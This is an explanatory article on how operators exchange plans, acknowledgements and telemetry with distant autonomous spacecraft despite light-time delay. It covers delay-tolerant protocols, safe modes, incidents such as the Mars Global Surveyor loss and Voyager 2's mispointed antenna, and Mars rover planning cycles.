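# Exchanging plans, confirmations and state information with autonomous spacecraft when Earth cannot reply in time

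## Why Earth cannot confirm a distant spacecraft's decisions in time

Radio signals take minutes or hours to reach spacecraft far beyond the Moon, so the engineers and scientists who run a mission, its operators, cannot steer the craft in real time. They prepare instructions in advance and send them (the uplink). The spacecraft carries them out and later sends back its measurements and status reports, or telemetry (the downlink). Traditionally, the instructions form a command sequence, a list of commands that the spacecraft runs at set times or in a set order. Some missions leave more to onboard autonomy, software that chooses actions based on current conditions without waiting for Earth. Operators must then agree beforehand which decisions the spacecraft may make alone, and within what limits. This is the spacecraft's delegated authority, and the operators learn only afterwards how the spacecraft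 used it.

### How long a signal takes

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The one-way light time is the distance divided by that speed:

t = d / c

According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, light from Earth takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and 4 hours 10 minutes to reach Neptune. Jupiter orbits about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth does, so it is roughly 4.2 to 6.2 Earth–Sun distances from Earth. Light travels one Earth–Sun distance in 8 minutes 20 seconds, so it takes about 35 to 52 minutes to reach Jupiter.

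| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way light time | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | about 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | about 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Jupiter, nearest | about 630 million km | 35 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Jupiter, farthest | about 930 million km | 52 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
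| Neptune, average | 4.5 billion km | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Voyager 1, 18 November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | 24 hours | 48 hours |

Voyager 1 is the most distant spacecraft. Its project manager, Suzy Dodd, said in *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025) that she would receive a reply to a greeting sent at 8 a.m. on Monday at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday.

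These values are minimums because relays and signal processing add delay, which near Earth can exceed the light time itself. Light takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, but Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, put the round-trip delay at about 3 seconds for the Apollo Moon missions and expect 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme.

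### Delay, gaps in contact and low data rate

Delay is one of three limits on communication that are easily confused but have different remedies. It depends only on distance, so engineering cannot shorten it.

Gaps in contact come from geometry and scheduling. A spacecraft can exchange data with Earth only during a contact window, when an antenna is free and has a clear view. NASA communicates with its distant missions through the Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia that many spacecraft share. Mars rovers also send data through orbiters, which can relay it only while they are above the rover's horizon. The longest regular gap at Mars is solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. Parisi and colleagues note that it blocks communication completely for nearly two weeks. Light would still take only about 22 minutes to make the trip, but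 a message that misses the last window before conjunction is delayed by about two weeks. More antennas or relay orbiters would shorten most of the ordinary gaps.

The data rate limits how much a spacecraft can send during a contact. Voyager 1 transmits at about 23 watts, and according to The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026), its data reach the ground at around 160 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take almost 14 hours to transmit, on top of the 24 hours each bit takes to reach Earth. Bigger dishes and stronger transmitters can raise the rate. Where it is low, operators receive only a summary of what happened on board, and they have to decide in advance what the summary should contain.

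### A stop command that arrives too late

Suppose a rover on Mars takes a picture while driving, and an operator on Earth sees something dangerous in it. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away, so a signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel each way. Assume that the operator needs 5 minutes to decide, that an antenna is available throughout, and that the rover drives at 100 metres an hour, a round number of the right order of magnitude for a Mars rover.

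- At 0 minutes the rover takes the picture.
- At 12.5 minutes the picture reaches Earth. The rover is already 21 metres further on.
- At 17.5 minutes the operator sends a command to stop. The rover has driven 29 metres.
- At 30 minutes the command reaches the rover and takes effect, 50 metres from where the rover took the picture.
- At 42.5 minutes the operator learns whether the rover stopped.

The quantity that matters is the age of the information at the moment when the command takes effect. With L for the one-way light time, T for thinking time and W for any wait for contact:

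age = 2L + T + W

In this example, the picture is 25 + 5 + 0, or 30, minutes old when Earth's command reaches the rover. Multiplying that age by the rover's speed gives the distance it travels before Earth can intervene. The rover would reach a rock 10 metres ahead after 6 minutes, before the picture was halfway to Earth. Quicker operators would hardly help, since even with an instant decision the picture would be 25 minutes old and the rover would have travelled 42 metres. The rover must therefore be able to avoid the rock by itself, or the plan must account for the rock before the drive begins.

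The wait for contact can be much larger than every other term in the formula. If the next window opened eight hours after the operator's decision, the information would be eight and a half hours old when the command arrived, and the drive would be over. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports drives of 210 and 246 metres in December 2025. At the assumed speed, the longer one would take about two and a half hours.

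Thinking time is also usually far more than 5 minutes. Mars rover operators normally work to a planning cycle, often one sol long (a Martian solar day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes), rather than watching a drive and reacting to it. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of rover operators, describes this tactical planning. The team starts from the latest downlink and the relevant part of a longer plan. Scientists choose observations, engineers run simulations to check which ones the rover has the resources for, and the team translates every agreed activity into commands for the next sol. An activity late in that sol therefore rests on telemetry that is about a day old, even when the signal took only 12 minutes to arrive.

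Signal travel was a similarly small share of the delay for Voyager 1, which is farther away, taking less than two of the nine days between sending a command and identifying the result. In late 2023 the spacecraft began sending unusable data, and on 1 March 2024 engineers sent a command meant to make the computer that packages its data try different parts of its software. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* gives a light time of 22.5 hours each way, so the result came back on 3 March. Engineers began decoding it on 7 March and recognised it on 10 March as a readout of the computer's memory.

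### Three meanings of "confirmation"

Engineers and journalists use the word "confirmation" for three different messages: people's approval before an action, notice to the sender that a message has arrived, and a report of what the spacecraft did. A spacecraft can receive a command and fail to carry it out, so confirmation of receipt alone proves little about the result.

In September 2024 NASA ordered Voyager 2 to switch off one of its instruments to save power. The command took 19 hours to arrive, as CNN reported, and a return signal reached Earth 19 hours later. Such a signal can confirm that the spacecraft received the command or that the instrument is off, depending on what data it carries.

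A signal can even arrive without carrying any data. In November 2026 an antenna in Australia was still picking up Voyager 1's carrier, the plain radio wave on which a spacecraft imprints its data, but the data had stopped. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, engineers could infer from the carrier alone that the spacecraft was keeping its antenna pointed at Earth and that its transmitter worked. They could not tell what the instruments were measuring or why the data had stopped.

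Receipts and reports reach Earth late, but the spacecraft can keep working in the meantime. When an action needs approval, the spacecraft has to wait for the reply before it can act. Under the conditions of the stop command above, a rover that asked permission for each step would stand still for 30 minutes every time, and ten requests would take five hours. During a landing, it could not wait at all. Operators therefore approve a plan, or a range of permitted decisions, before the uplink, and after that they can only read reports.

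### From move-and-wait to supervisory control

Engineers began to study this problem before any spacecraft had landed softly on another world. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, asked people to follow a moving target through a control system with an artificial delay. William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then studied remote handling, in which a person works a mechanical arm from a distance and watches the result on a screen. He found that people coped with a delay by moving the arm a little, waiting to see the result, and then moving again. This strategy, known as move-and-wait, worked even though many engineers had supposed that a delay would make remote handling impossible.

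Operators can work through a delay by making a move and then waiting to see the result, and the time this adds is easy to calculate. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated Ferrell's test with a more capable arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and fitted a plate over a peg while watching a television picture that video recorders delayed by 3.5 seconds. Completion time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found, and the delay did the most harm to the parts of the task that needed the greatest precision. Ten waits added 35 seconds. By the same rule, ten waits would add more than four hours at a Mars round trip of 25 minutes, and 20 days for Voyager 1. Nobody has tested the rule at such delays, but the added time cannot be lower because each wait must last at least one round trip.

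Ferrell and his MIT colleague Thomas Sheridan proposed reducing the number of waits by letting the remote machine make some decisions itself. McCandlish, one of Sheridan's students, tried this early on in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1966), which simulated a pair of mechanical fingers that had to put a block into a hole. The person at the controls could steer the fingers directly or call up one of three automatic routines, which would grasp and lift the block, search for the hole, or lower the block and let go. Each routine used simulated touch sensors, ran without further instructions and returned control when it finished. McCandlish tested the arrangement on three friends and concluded only that it had some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control. He described the person's role as changing from an "operator" who makes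 each movement to a "supervisor" who issues complex instructions and expects the machine to carry them out or, if it cannot, to ask for new ones.

This is supervisory control. Sheridan later defined it in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* as an arrangement in which a human sends a machine goals, constraints, plans, contingencies and orders, and the machine reports its accomplishments and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. Between these exchanges, the machine acts on its instructions and its own sensing.

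Under this scheme, much of what operators send is intent, meaning their goals, priorities and limits rather than the exact steps. For example, they might send "Photograph that outcrop before dark, keep the battery above half, and give up the soil measurement if time runs short" instead of "Drive 40 metres north, then take a picture at 13:00". The machine can then change the order or timing when conditions differ from the forecast, but the operators are less sure what it will do. Intent is also hard to write down. McCandlish noted that supervisors must organise their thoughts to suit the language the machine accepts.

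### Cars, medical software and vacuum cleaners

Autonomous systems on Earth also act on intent, but Chan and colleagues write that they have safeguards a spacecraft lacks. A human can take control of an autonomous car at any time, and medical diagnostic programs rely on a human to confirm their output. A Roomba, the household robot vacuum cleaner, can be allowed to make mistakes because the consequences are minor. The study states this contrast in its conclusion and does not test it.

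The contrast is weakest for the car, because a driver may also be unable to react in time. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before doing anything, nearly the distance the rover covered in half an hour. Sheridan notes that supervisory control has advantages even without a communication delay, wherever a machine must react faster than a person can. A driverless taxi also has nobody at the wheel to take over. The human's response time matters relative to the time left before harm occurs, and by that measure a slow rover and a fast car can be similar. The driver still has the advantage of seeing a correction's effect at once and being able to correct again, while the rover's operator waits 25 minutes for each attempt.

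Some spacecraft decisions can wait for approval from Earth, just as a diagnosis by medical software can usually wait for a doctor. A parked rover loses little but time by waiting, and a spacecraft that detects a serious fault can often enter safe mode, a minimal state in which it protects itself until instructions arrive. Approval is impossible only when the situation changes faster than a reply can arrive, as in a landing or a fast flyby. In other cases, waiting for approval uses up mission time.

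Mistakes can be harder to correct on a distant spacecraft than on a household robot. A person can lift a stuck robot vacuum cleaner off a rug, but when NASA's Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil in 2009, Buntz recalls, NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. A car crash can do far more harm than the loss of a rover, so high stakes are not unique to space. A distant spacecraft differs because it tends to lack several safeguards at once. Nobody can interrupt a fast action, approve it at the time, or go there afterwards to repair the damage.

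### Four questions to ask of any mission

How much control people keep under these conditions varies from one mission to the next. The answers to four questions describe that control more precisely than the word "autonomous" does.

1. What did people send? It may have been exact commands, a goal with priorities, or a set of limits.
2. What could the system decide alone? A rover that may steer around a rock has less delegated authority than one that may drop an observation from its day.
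3. What came back, and when? The answer should say whether the message was a receipt or a report of the result, and how old it was on arrival.
4. What could people still change? In the example of the stop command, the operator could change nothing about the first 50 metres of the drive, but could still change everything after that.

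## How commands are delivered and acknowledged, and what happens when contact is lost

A spacecraft can carry out a plan only if the whole plan reaches it, and radio links across the solar system lose some data. Computers on Earth repair such losses by exchanging quick acknowledgements, but deep-space missions need methods that tolerate long delays and gaps in contact. The spacecraft must also be able to keep itself safe when all contact is lost, which has happened more than once because of a command from Earth.

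### Why ordinary internet methods fail at Mars

Much internet traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which requires one computer to request a connection and receive a reply before any data can be sent. This round trip takes a few hundredths of a second between two European cities, but 25 minutes between Earth and Mars at their average distance. In practice, a connection to Mars would never open, because ordinary software times out after a few minutes, while the first request is still on its way.

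More patient software would run into a second limit. A TCP sender may have only a certain amount of unacknowledged data under way at once. In the protocol's original form, that amount is 65,535 bytes per round trip, so with a round trip of 1,500 seconds the highest possible rate is

65,535 bytes / 1,500 s ≈ 44 bytes per second

or about 350 bits per second, however powerful the radio. A one-megabyte file would take more than six hours. Later extensions raise the limit, but TCP still treats lost data as a sign of a crowded network and slows down. It also needs both computers to be reachable throughout, and gaps in contact rule that out.

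### Sending first and repairing afterwards

Space agencies agree on common technical standards through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which addresses this problem with the CCSDS File Delivery Protocol (CFDP). According to *Primer for The CCSDS File Delivery Protocol* (Taylor, 2012), the European Space Agency (ESA) proposed CFDP in 1998 and CCSDS first published it in 2002. By 2012 many NASA missions used it, but ESA missions did not yet. The James Webb Space Telescope, which began observing in 2022, uses CFDP to send its data to Earth. CCSDS (2020) is the fifth issue of the standard.

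CFDP has a "best effort" mode, which sends a file once and hopes, and a reliable mode, which repairs losses. Leodos' *CFDP*, a software project's guide to the protocol, sets out the first steps of the reliable mode:

1. The sender transmits the file's name, size and options, and does not wait for an answer.
2. It transmits the whole file in numbered pieces, one after another.
3. It transmits an end-of-file message with a checksum, a number calculated from the complete file.
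4. The receiver works out which pieces are missing and sends back a list of the gaps.
5. The sender transmits those pieces again.

The last two steps repeat until the file is complete. The receiver then calculates the file's checksum, and if it matches the sender's, the receiver sends a message that the transfer has finished. The sender has to keep its copy of the file until that message arrives.

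The receiver can request a missing piece as soon as it notices the gap, or it can hold all its requests until the end-of-file message arrives. The second option, called deferred mode, starts the repair a little later but needs only one short message per pass, so it suits a spacecraft that has little time or power for replies.

Suppose a spacecraft at Mars sends a file of 1,000 pieces and the link loses 2% of what it carries. After k passes, the expected number of missing pieces is 1,000 × 0.02^k. The times below start when the spacecraft finishes its first pass and exclude the short time needed to send the repeats.

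| Pass | Expected pieces still missing | Chance that the file is complete | Time when the pass reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 2 in a billion | 12.5 minutes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 67% | 37.5 minutes |
| 3 | 0.008 | 99.2% | 62.5 minutes |

With an average of 0.4 missing pieces, usually nothing is missing, and sometimes one or two pieces are. Three passes are almost always enough, and they take about an hour after the first transmission ends. If the spacecraft waited for an acknowledgement of each piece before sending the next, the 1,000 round trips would take more than 17 days. The calculation assumes that each piece is lost independently, but real losses often come in bursts, for instance when rain crosses a ground station. The list of gaps can also be lost, and the receiver then has to send it again. If contact ends between passes, the spacecraft has to resend the missing pieces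 in the next contact window.

### Storing messages until the next link opens

A rover's data usually travel through an orbiter, and the rover, the orbiter and Earth may never all be in contact at once. To work over such routes, the Bundle Protocol wraps the data in a bundle that carries its destination, creation time and lifetime. Each computer along the route stores the bundle until the next link opens, then forwards it. Lost pieces can also be replaced separately on each leg. Replacing a piece lost between the rover and the orbiter takes a fraction of a second because they are so close together. Only a loss on the leg to Earth takes 25 minutes to repair.

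When a bundle's lifetime runs out, the computer holding it deletes it. Suppose operators send a correction to a rover's afternoon drive and give it a lifetime of six hours. If the next relay pass is eight hours away, the orbiter deletes the correction, and the rover never receives an instruction about a drive that is already over. Science data need much longer lifetimes, because anything below two weeks could expire during solar conjunction. However, very long lifetimes can fill an orbiter's memory with messages nobody needs any more.

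So far, missions have used the Bundle Protocol routinely only near Earth. The International Space Station has used it since 2016, and PACE, a NASA satellite launched in February 2024 to observe the oceans and the atmosphere, relies on it in daily operations. Its use in deep space has been mostly experimental. In 2008 NASA exchanged images through a spacecraft more than 30 million kilometres away. Mars orbiters also store rover data and pass them on, but people on Earth schedule those relay passes in advance.

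### What a receipt leaves open

The finished message at the end of a file transfer confirms only that the file arrived, and a command in it can still fail months later. *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) describes how commands are handled on New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015. The spacecraft receives a command sequence, accepts it and stores it in memory, then runs each command when its clock reaches the time attached to that command. An ordinary sequence covers two or three weeks, and a sequence for hibernation, when most of the spacecraft is off, can cover a year.

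A report that a command ran is little evidence that it achieved its purpose. Telemetry may show that a camera took 20 pictures when all 20 show empty sky. A checksum can't catch a mistake that was in the file before it left Earth, because the file still arrives exactly as operators sent it, and the spacecraft may then carry out the mistake.

### Mars Global Surveyor, 2006

NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in this way. The orbiter had two redundant control systems, each storing a copy of the number that set where it would point its main antenna in an emergency. In September 2005 operators updated the two copies at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was harmless, but a later memory readout revealed it, and in June 2006 the team sent a command to make the two values match.

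That command contained the wrong memory addresses. As NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, explains, it corrupted two parameters. One error removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn, and the other spoiled the emergency antenna direction. The errors lay in memory for five months. Then, on 2 November 2006, operators sent a routine command to move the panels, and the failure ran as follows:

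1. One panel turned until it hit its mechanical stop.
2. The orbiter's fault protection, the onboard software and hardware that detect failures and respond without help from Earth, registered a stuck panel and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, a form of safe mode.
3. The orientation for that mode exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and it overheated.
4. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery.
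5. The other battery could not power the spacecraft alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.
6. The main antenna pointed away from Earth all this time, so controllers could not see the problem.

The controllers had one 13-minute contact near the start of this chain of events. Telemetry showed numerous alarms, but also that the orbiter had switched to a backup controller and that the panel was moving freely. Nothing indicated immediate danger. Mars was then almost on the far side of the Sun, and signals took over 40 minutes to make the round trip, so even a command sent at the start of the contact could not have produced a reply before the contact ended. At the next contact, two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. Other equipment at the ground stations recorded a faint signal that day, but nobody found the recording until the following week. NASA ended its recovery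 efforts on 28 January 2007.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were too weak to catch the errors. It also faulted the design, because fault protection had put the spacecraft in an orientation that was unsafe for a battery, and telemetry gave the ground too little information about the original fault. Budgets and staff had shrunk as NASA extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can raise the risk.

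*Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), quotes the board's chair blaming "a computer error" made five months earlier. That wording is misleading, because people specified the addresses and the computer wrote to them as instructed. Two of the board's recommendations fit the case better. It advised missions to review every non-routine change to stored data more thoroughly before sending it, and to check whether their emergency modes could overheat the spacecraft.

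### Voyager 2, 2023

On 21 July 2023 a series of planned commands mistakenly turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was 19.9 billion kilometres away, so the centre of its beam missed Earth by almost 700 million kilometres, more than four times the distance between Earth and the Sun. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reported that the spacecraft could no longer send data to Earth or receive commands, which meant it could not receive the one that would have corrected the error.

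Voyager 2 could restore contact by itself, because a stored program resets its orientation several times a year to point its antenna at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. "That is a long time to wait," project manager Suzanne Dodd said, and her team decided to try sending commands sooner, according to Michigan Public's *After a 12.3 billion-mile 'shout,' NASA regains full contact with Voyager 2* (2023).

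By 1 August, several ground antennas together had detected Voyager 2's carrier signal. It was too faint to yield data, but it showed that the spacecraft was still operating. The station in Canberra, Australia, then sent what JPL described as a "shout", a command to turn the spacecraft's antenna back toward Earth. The command had to reach the antenna from the wrong angle, and the team could not tell beforehand whether the spacecraft would receive it. Signals took 18.5 hours each way, so 37 hours passed before science data and telemetry began to arrive on 4 August. The data could reach Earth only if the antenna had turned, so their arrival confirmed both that the spacecraft had received the command and that it had carried it out.

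Both teams had sent a command that broke the link they needed to correct it, but Voyager 2 could survive much longer without their help. It gets its power from decaying plutonium, so it could run for months while pointing the wrong way. Mars Global Surveyor depended on sunlight and had about 12 hours. Voyager 2's scheduled reset was also independent of the mistaken commands, whereas the June upload to Mars Global Surveyor had damaged the setting that its emergency mode relied on.

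### Timers that detect silence

Voyager 2's reset runs on fixed dates, whether or not anything is wrong, whereas a command-loss timer triggers a response only when the spacecraft has gone too long without a command. Each valid command from Earth restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, typically after days or weeks, the software proceeds as if something on board were blocking reception. It works through a stored list of remedies, such as switching to the backup receiver, changing antennas or turning the spacecraft, and waits after each one for a command.

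The timer runs out whether the receiver is broken or the ground team has sent nothing. In April 1978 Voyager 2's controllers sent no commands for a week. The timer ran out and switched the spacecraft to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The main receiver failed for good soon after the software switched back to it, and Voyager 2 has used the impaired backup ever since.

If the timer's limit is shorter than a planned gap in contact, such as solar conjunction, the timer will trigger a response when nothing is wrong. A long limit, however, does not protect against a fast failure. On Mars Global Surveyor, the batteries ran out long before a timer set to several days would have expired.

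### Safe mode on the way to Pluto

Safe mode, like a long timer, works only if the spacecraft can safely wait. On New Horizons, onboard rules compare telemetry with expected values. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that during cruise, a serious fault makes the software suspend the command sequence, set the spacecraft spinning for stability, and point it at Earth to await instructions. If the stored position data are no longer valid, the spacecraft can point at the Sun instead. From the outer solar system, Earth always appears close to the Sun, so an antenna with a wider beam can still pick up commands.

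The spacecraft entered this mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, while the team was sending it the sequence for the nine days around the flyby. The uplink began at 4:21 a.m. Eastern time, and at 1:10 p.m., one round trip later, Bowman and her colleagues saw from the telemetry that the main computer was receiving the commands. At 1:54 p.m. the signal disappeared.

The main computer had been compressing stored data while writing the new sequence to permanent memory, and doing both overloaded it. It stopped producing its heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the rest of the system it is working. The autonomy software switched to the backup computer, and the spacecraft went into safe mode. Contact returned at 3:11 p.m. NASA concluded that no hardware or software had failed and that the cause was a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence. As with Mars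 Global Surveyor and Voyager 2, the trouble began with commands that the spacecraft had received correctly.

A round trip took almost nine hours, and Bowman writes that there was time for four before the flyby sequence was due to start. The team planned to use three for the recovery and keep one in reserve. The first recovery commands left Earth at 3:40 a.m. on 5 July, nearly 14 hours after the signal disappeared, and the last steps were complete by about 9:30 a.m. on 6 July. The flyby sequence started on schedule the next day.

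To concentrate on this work, mission leaders gave up the observations planned for those days. Lakdawalla (2015) reports in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations remaining until the end of the close approach, and that none of the 30 was essential to its main goals.

### When stopping would lose the mission

The same response on 14 July would have been a disaster. The spacecraft was travelling at about 50,000 kilometres an hour and could not slow down. It would pass Pluto that day whether it was working or not, according to Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*. The most important observations began about three days before closest approach, and the team expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault. They therefore scheduled the flyby sequence to start seven days before closest approach,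 so that a fault just before the start would still leave enough time to recover.

The engineers changed how the spacecraft would respond to faults after the start. In encounter mode, which covered those nine days, the software would keep the sequence running and protect as many observations as it could. If the computer reset, it would restart and rejoin the timeline after about seven minutes. Lakdawalla reports that the planners scheduled each of the most important observations twice, at least that far apart, so that one reset could not spoil both attempts. Both computers stored the full sequence, and the team had rehearsed parts of it in flight in 2012 and 2013.

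The team also prepared for the possible loss of New Horizons by having it send home a sample of the best data from each instrument on 12 and 13 July. The spacecraft could not observe Pluto and point its antenna at Earth at the same time, so it had to stay silent for about 22 hours around closest approach. Its signal returned on schedule on the evening of 14 July.

Encounter mode puts the spacecraft at greater risk, because continuing after a fault can make the fault worse. The risk is reasonable when the next few hours matter more than everything the spacecraft could do afterwards, but not during years of empty cruise. A Mars landing leaves even less choice. It takes about seven minutes, usually less than the one-way light time, and a lander that suspended its sequence halfway down would crash. A spacecraft descending to an asteroid can break off and climb away.

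### Two faults at Mars, November 2026

In November 2026, science work was suspended on two NASA spacecraft at Mars that had very different amounts of time to spare. On the first, the Perseverance rover, the radio it uses to reach the relay orbiters stopped sending its heartbeat to the main computer on 30 October. Discover's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* explains that each heartbeat resets a counter, and that after 25 missed heartbeats, or about 100 seconds, the computer switched on the backup radio and put the rover into safe mode. This counter resembles a command-loss timer, but it can react within minutes because it monitors a device on board, while a command-loss timer has to allow for days when Earth normally sends no commands.

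The team brought the rover out of safe mode and then found that the backup radio was transmitting at only about half its expected power. The team stopped using both radios until it knew more. Perseverance could still communicate directly with Earth, but only at 800 bits per second, compared with 2 million through an orbiter, according to Hackaday's *NASA’s Perseverance And Odyssey Teams Investigate Technical Issues* (2026). At those rates, a one-megabyte picture takes 4 seconds by relay and 2 hours 47 minutes directly. The rover was stable, so the team could wait. It reserved the slow link for data that could help explain the fault and left the science instruments idle, according to Infobae's *Dos misiones de la NASA sufrieron problemas técnicos* (2026).

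The orbiter 2001 Mars Odyssey had less time. It turns by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. One of its four wheels failed more than a decade ago, and a second stopped in early November. Odyssey could still turn with its thrusters, but Techno-Science's *Series of failures on Mars* reports that doing so would use up the remaining fuel in one to two months. Even in safe mode, with its science work stopped, Odyssey would have to keep its solar panels pointed at the Sun. A test got the stalled wheel moving again, but engineers did not know whether it would keep working.

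Odyssey also relays data for the rovers, and the relay network had already lost NASA's MAVEN orbiter, which went silent on 6 December 2025 after a routine pass behind Mars. *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (Warren, 2025) reports that telemetry from two days earlier had shown every system on MAVEN working normally, and that fragments of tracking data later showed it spinning unexpectedly. Without Odyssey, three relay orbiters would remain, one from NASA and two from ESA. NASA had hoped that both Perseverance and Odyssey would resume science by the end of November 2026, but by 30 November it had not announced that either was back to normal operations.

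## How Mars rover teams agree on a day's plan

A Mars rover team cannot plan the rover's day until data arrive that show where it stopped, what condition it is in and what the ground around it looks like. Operators can plan much earlier when they know where a spacecraft will be. New Horizons' operators could write the commands for the Pluto flyby far in advance, and Lakdawalla explains in *Mars Operations* that scientists can plan an orbiter's observations months ahead because navigators set its path long beforehand. A rover team has a few hours to turn the latest data into commands, and scientists and engineers with different priorities have to agree on the commands in that time.

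### From three months to one sol

Chan and colleagues describe three layers of planning, each covering a shorter period in more detail.

| Layer | Period | What the team settles |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | 2 to 3 months | Science goals and milestones, based on averages such as how far the rover can drive in a sol |
| Long-term plan | 3 to 5 sols | Specific observations, with better estimates of the energy and time available |
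| Tactical plan | usually 1 sol | Every activity, defined exactly and translated into commands |

The missions use other names for the middle layer of planning, which usually covers about a week ahead. On Curiosity, the car-sized NASA rover that landed in 2012, it is called "supratactical" planning, according to *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a case study of three stretches of that mission.

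One of the three began in autumn 2014, when Curiosity reached Pahrump Hills, the first exposed bedrock it had found at the base of Mount Sharp. The strategic plan was to cross the area several times, first surveying it with the rover's mast instruments and later returning to the best spots with its arm instruments. A single panorama showed nearly the whole slope, so scientists and rover drivers could choose outcrops and sketch a route before the rover set off. The weekly planners then gave the tactical team a skeleton plan for each sol, with a main objective, such as a drive to a certain outcrop, and limits on energy, time and data. The scientists could not choose exact targets for ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock to measure its composition, until the rover arrived and sent back closer pictures.

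Long-range plans include spare sols because some days go wrong. For Perseverance's first science campaign, on the floor of Jezero crater, the team allowed 23 spare sols alongside 151 useful ones. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) reports 61 sols on which a fault held up progress, for instance because a drive ended early or a plan never reached Mars. The campaign took 280 sols instead of 248.

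### One planning shift

After its morning uplink, a rover typically has three to five relay passes in a sol. Some of their data reach Earth too late for the team's next shift. The decisional pass is the last one whose data will arrive in time. Before that pass, the rover has to take the pictures the team needs for the next day's choices. It should not drive away after taking them, because they would then show a place it had left.

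A shift runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers check the rover's condition and what it did with the previous plan.
2. A kickoff meeting goes over that plan and the decisions the team must make today. On Perseverance, Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* explains, the team already knows from weekly planning whether the sol will involve drilling a core, grinding a rock surface or taking pictures. A documentarian records each decision and the reason for it, so that the next day's team knows both.
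3. Scientists propose targets, and engineers check them in simulations.
4. The team cuts what it cannot prepare before the deadline. A new kind of activity takes far more work than one it has commanded many times, so experienced staff have to judge each day how much will fit.
5. Engineers write the command sequences and check them against the flight rules, the mission's restrictions on what operators may command. When Perseverance landed in 2021, software checked about 60 of some 800 rules and people did much of the rest by hand, according to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a talk by engineers at JPL.
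6. The team reviews the complete bundle of sequences, approves it and sends it.

A rover may not receive a plan even after the team approves it. In July 2023 a transmitter failed at a Deep Space Network station, and Curiosity did not receive its plan for a three-sol weekend. Nothing was wrong with the rover, but it had no new instructions to carry out, a state the team calls runout (Free, 2023, *Planning Take Two*).

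### Fixed start times, margins and clean-up

In the conventional method, a master sequence controls the rover's activities for the sol. It starts smaller sequences, called submasters, at times fixed by people on Earth, and each submaster runs the commands for one group of activities. Perseverance used this method until October 2023, when onboard software began adjusting the timing within limits set by operators.

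Each block of activities ends with some margin, in case the work takes longer than predicted, and a clean-up, in case it runs past the margin. In an example sol from JPL (2022), a block before the drive contains a laser measurement and two sets of pictures, followed by margin and clean-up. Cold mechanisms have to warm up before they can move, so heaters for the mast and the driving motors run during other work.

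Suppose engineers expect a drive to take 60 minutes and add 20 minutes of margin and 10 of clean-up. The next block starts after 90 minutes whatever happens. If the drive takes only 45 minutes, the rover has 35 minutes with nothing to do. If the drive is still going after 80 minutes, the clean-up commands stop it so that the next block can start on time. Hazelrig and colleagues note that the clean-up on earlier missions was crude because it shut down every running sequence except the master. Perseverance's clean-up stops only the sequences in its own block, which makes it easier to run several blocks at once.

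Engineers have good reason to leave generous margins, because they cannot predict exactly how long a drive will take on unfamiliar ground or how quickly a motor will warm up on a particular morning. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that operators tend to overestimate the time and energy activities need, so their estimates can show the rover running out of either when it still has some left. The team then leaves out an observation that would have fitted in the plan.

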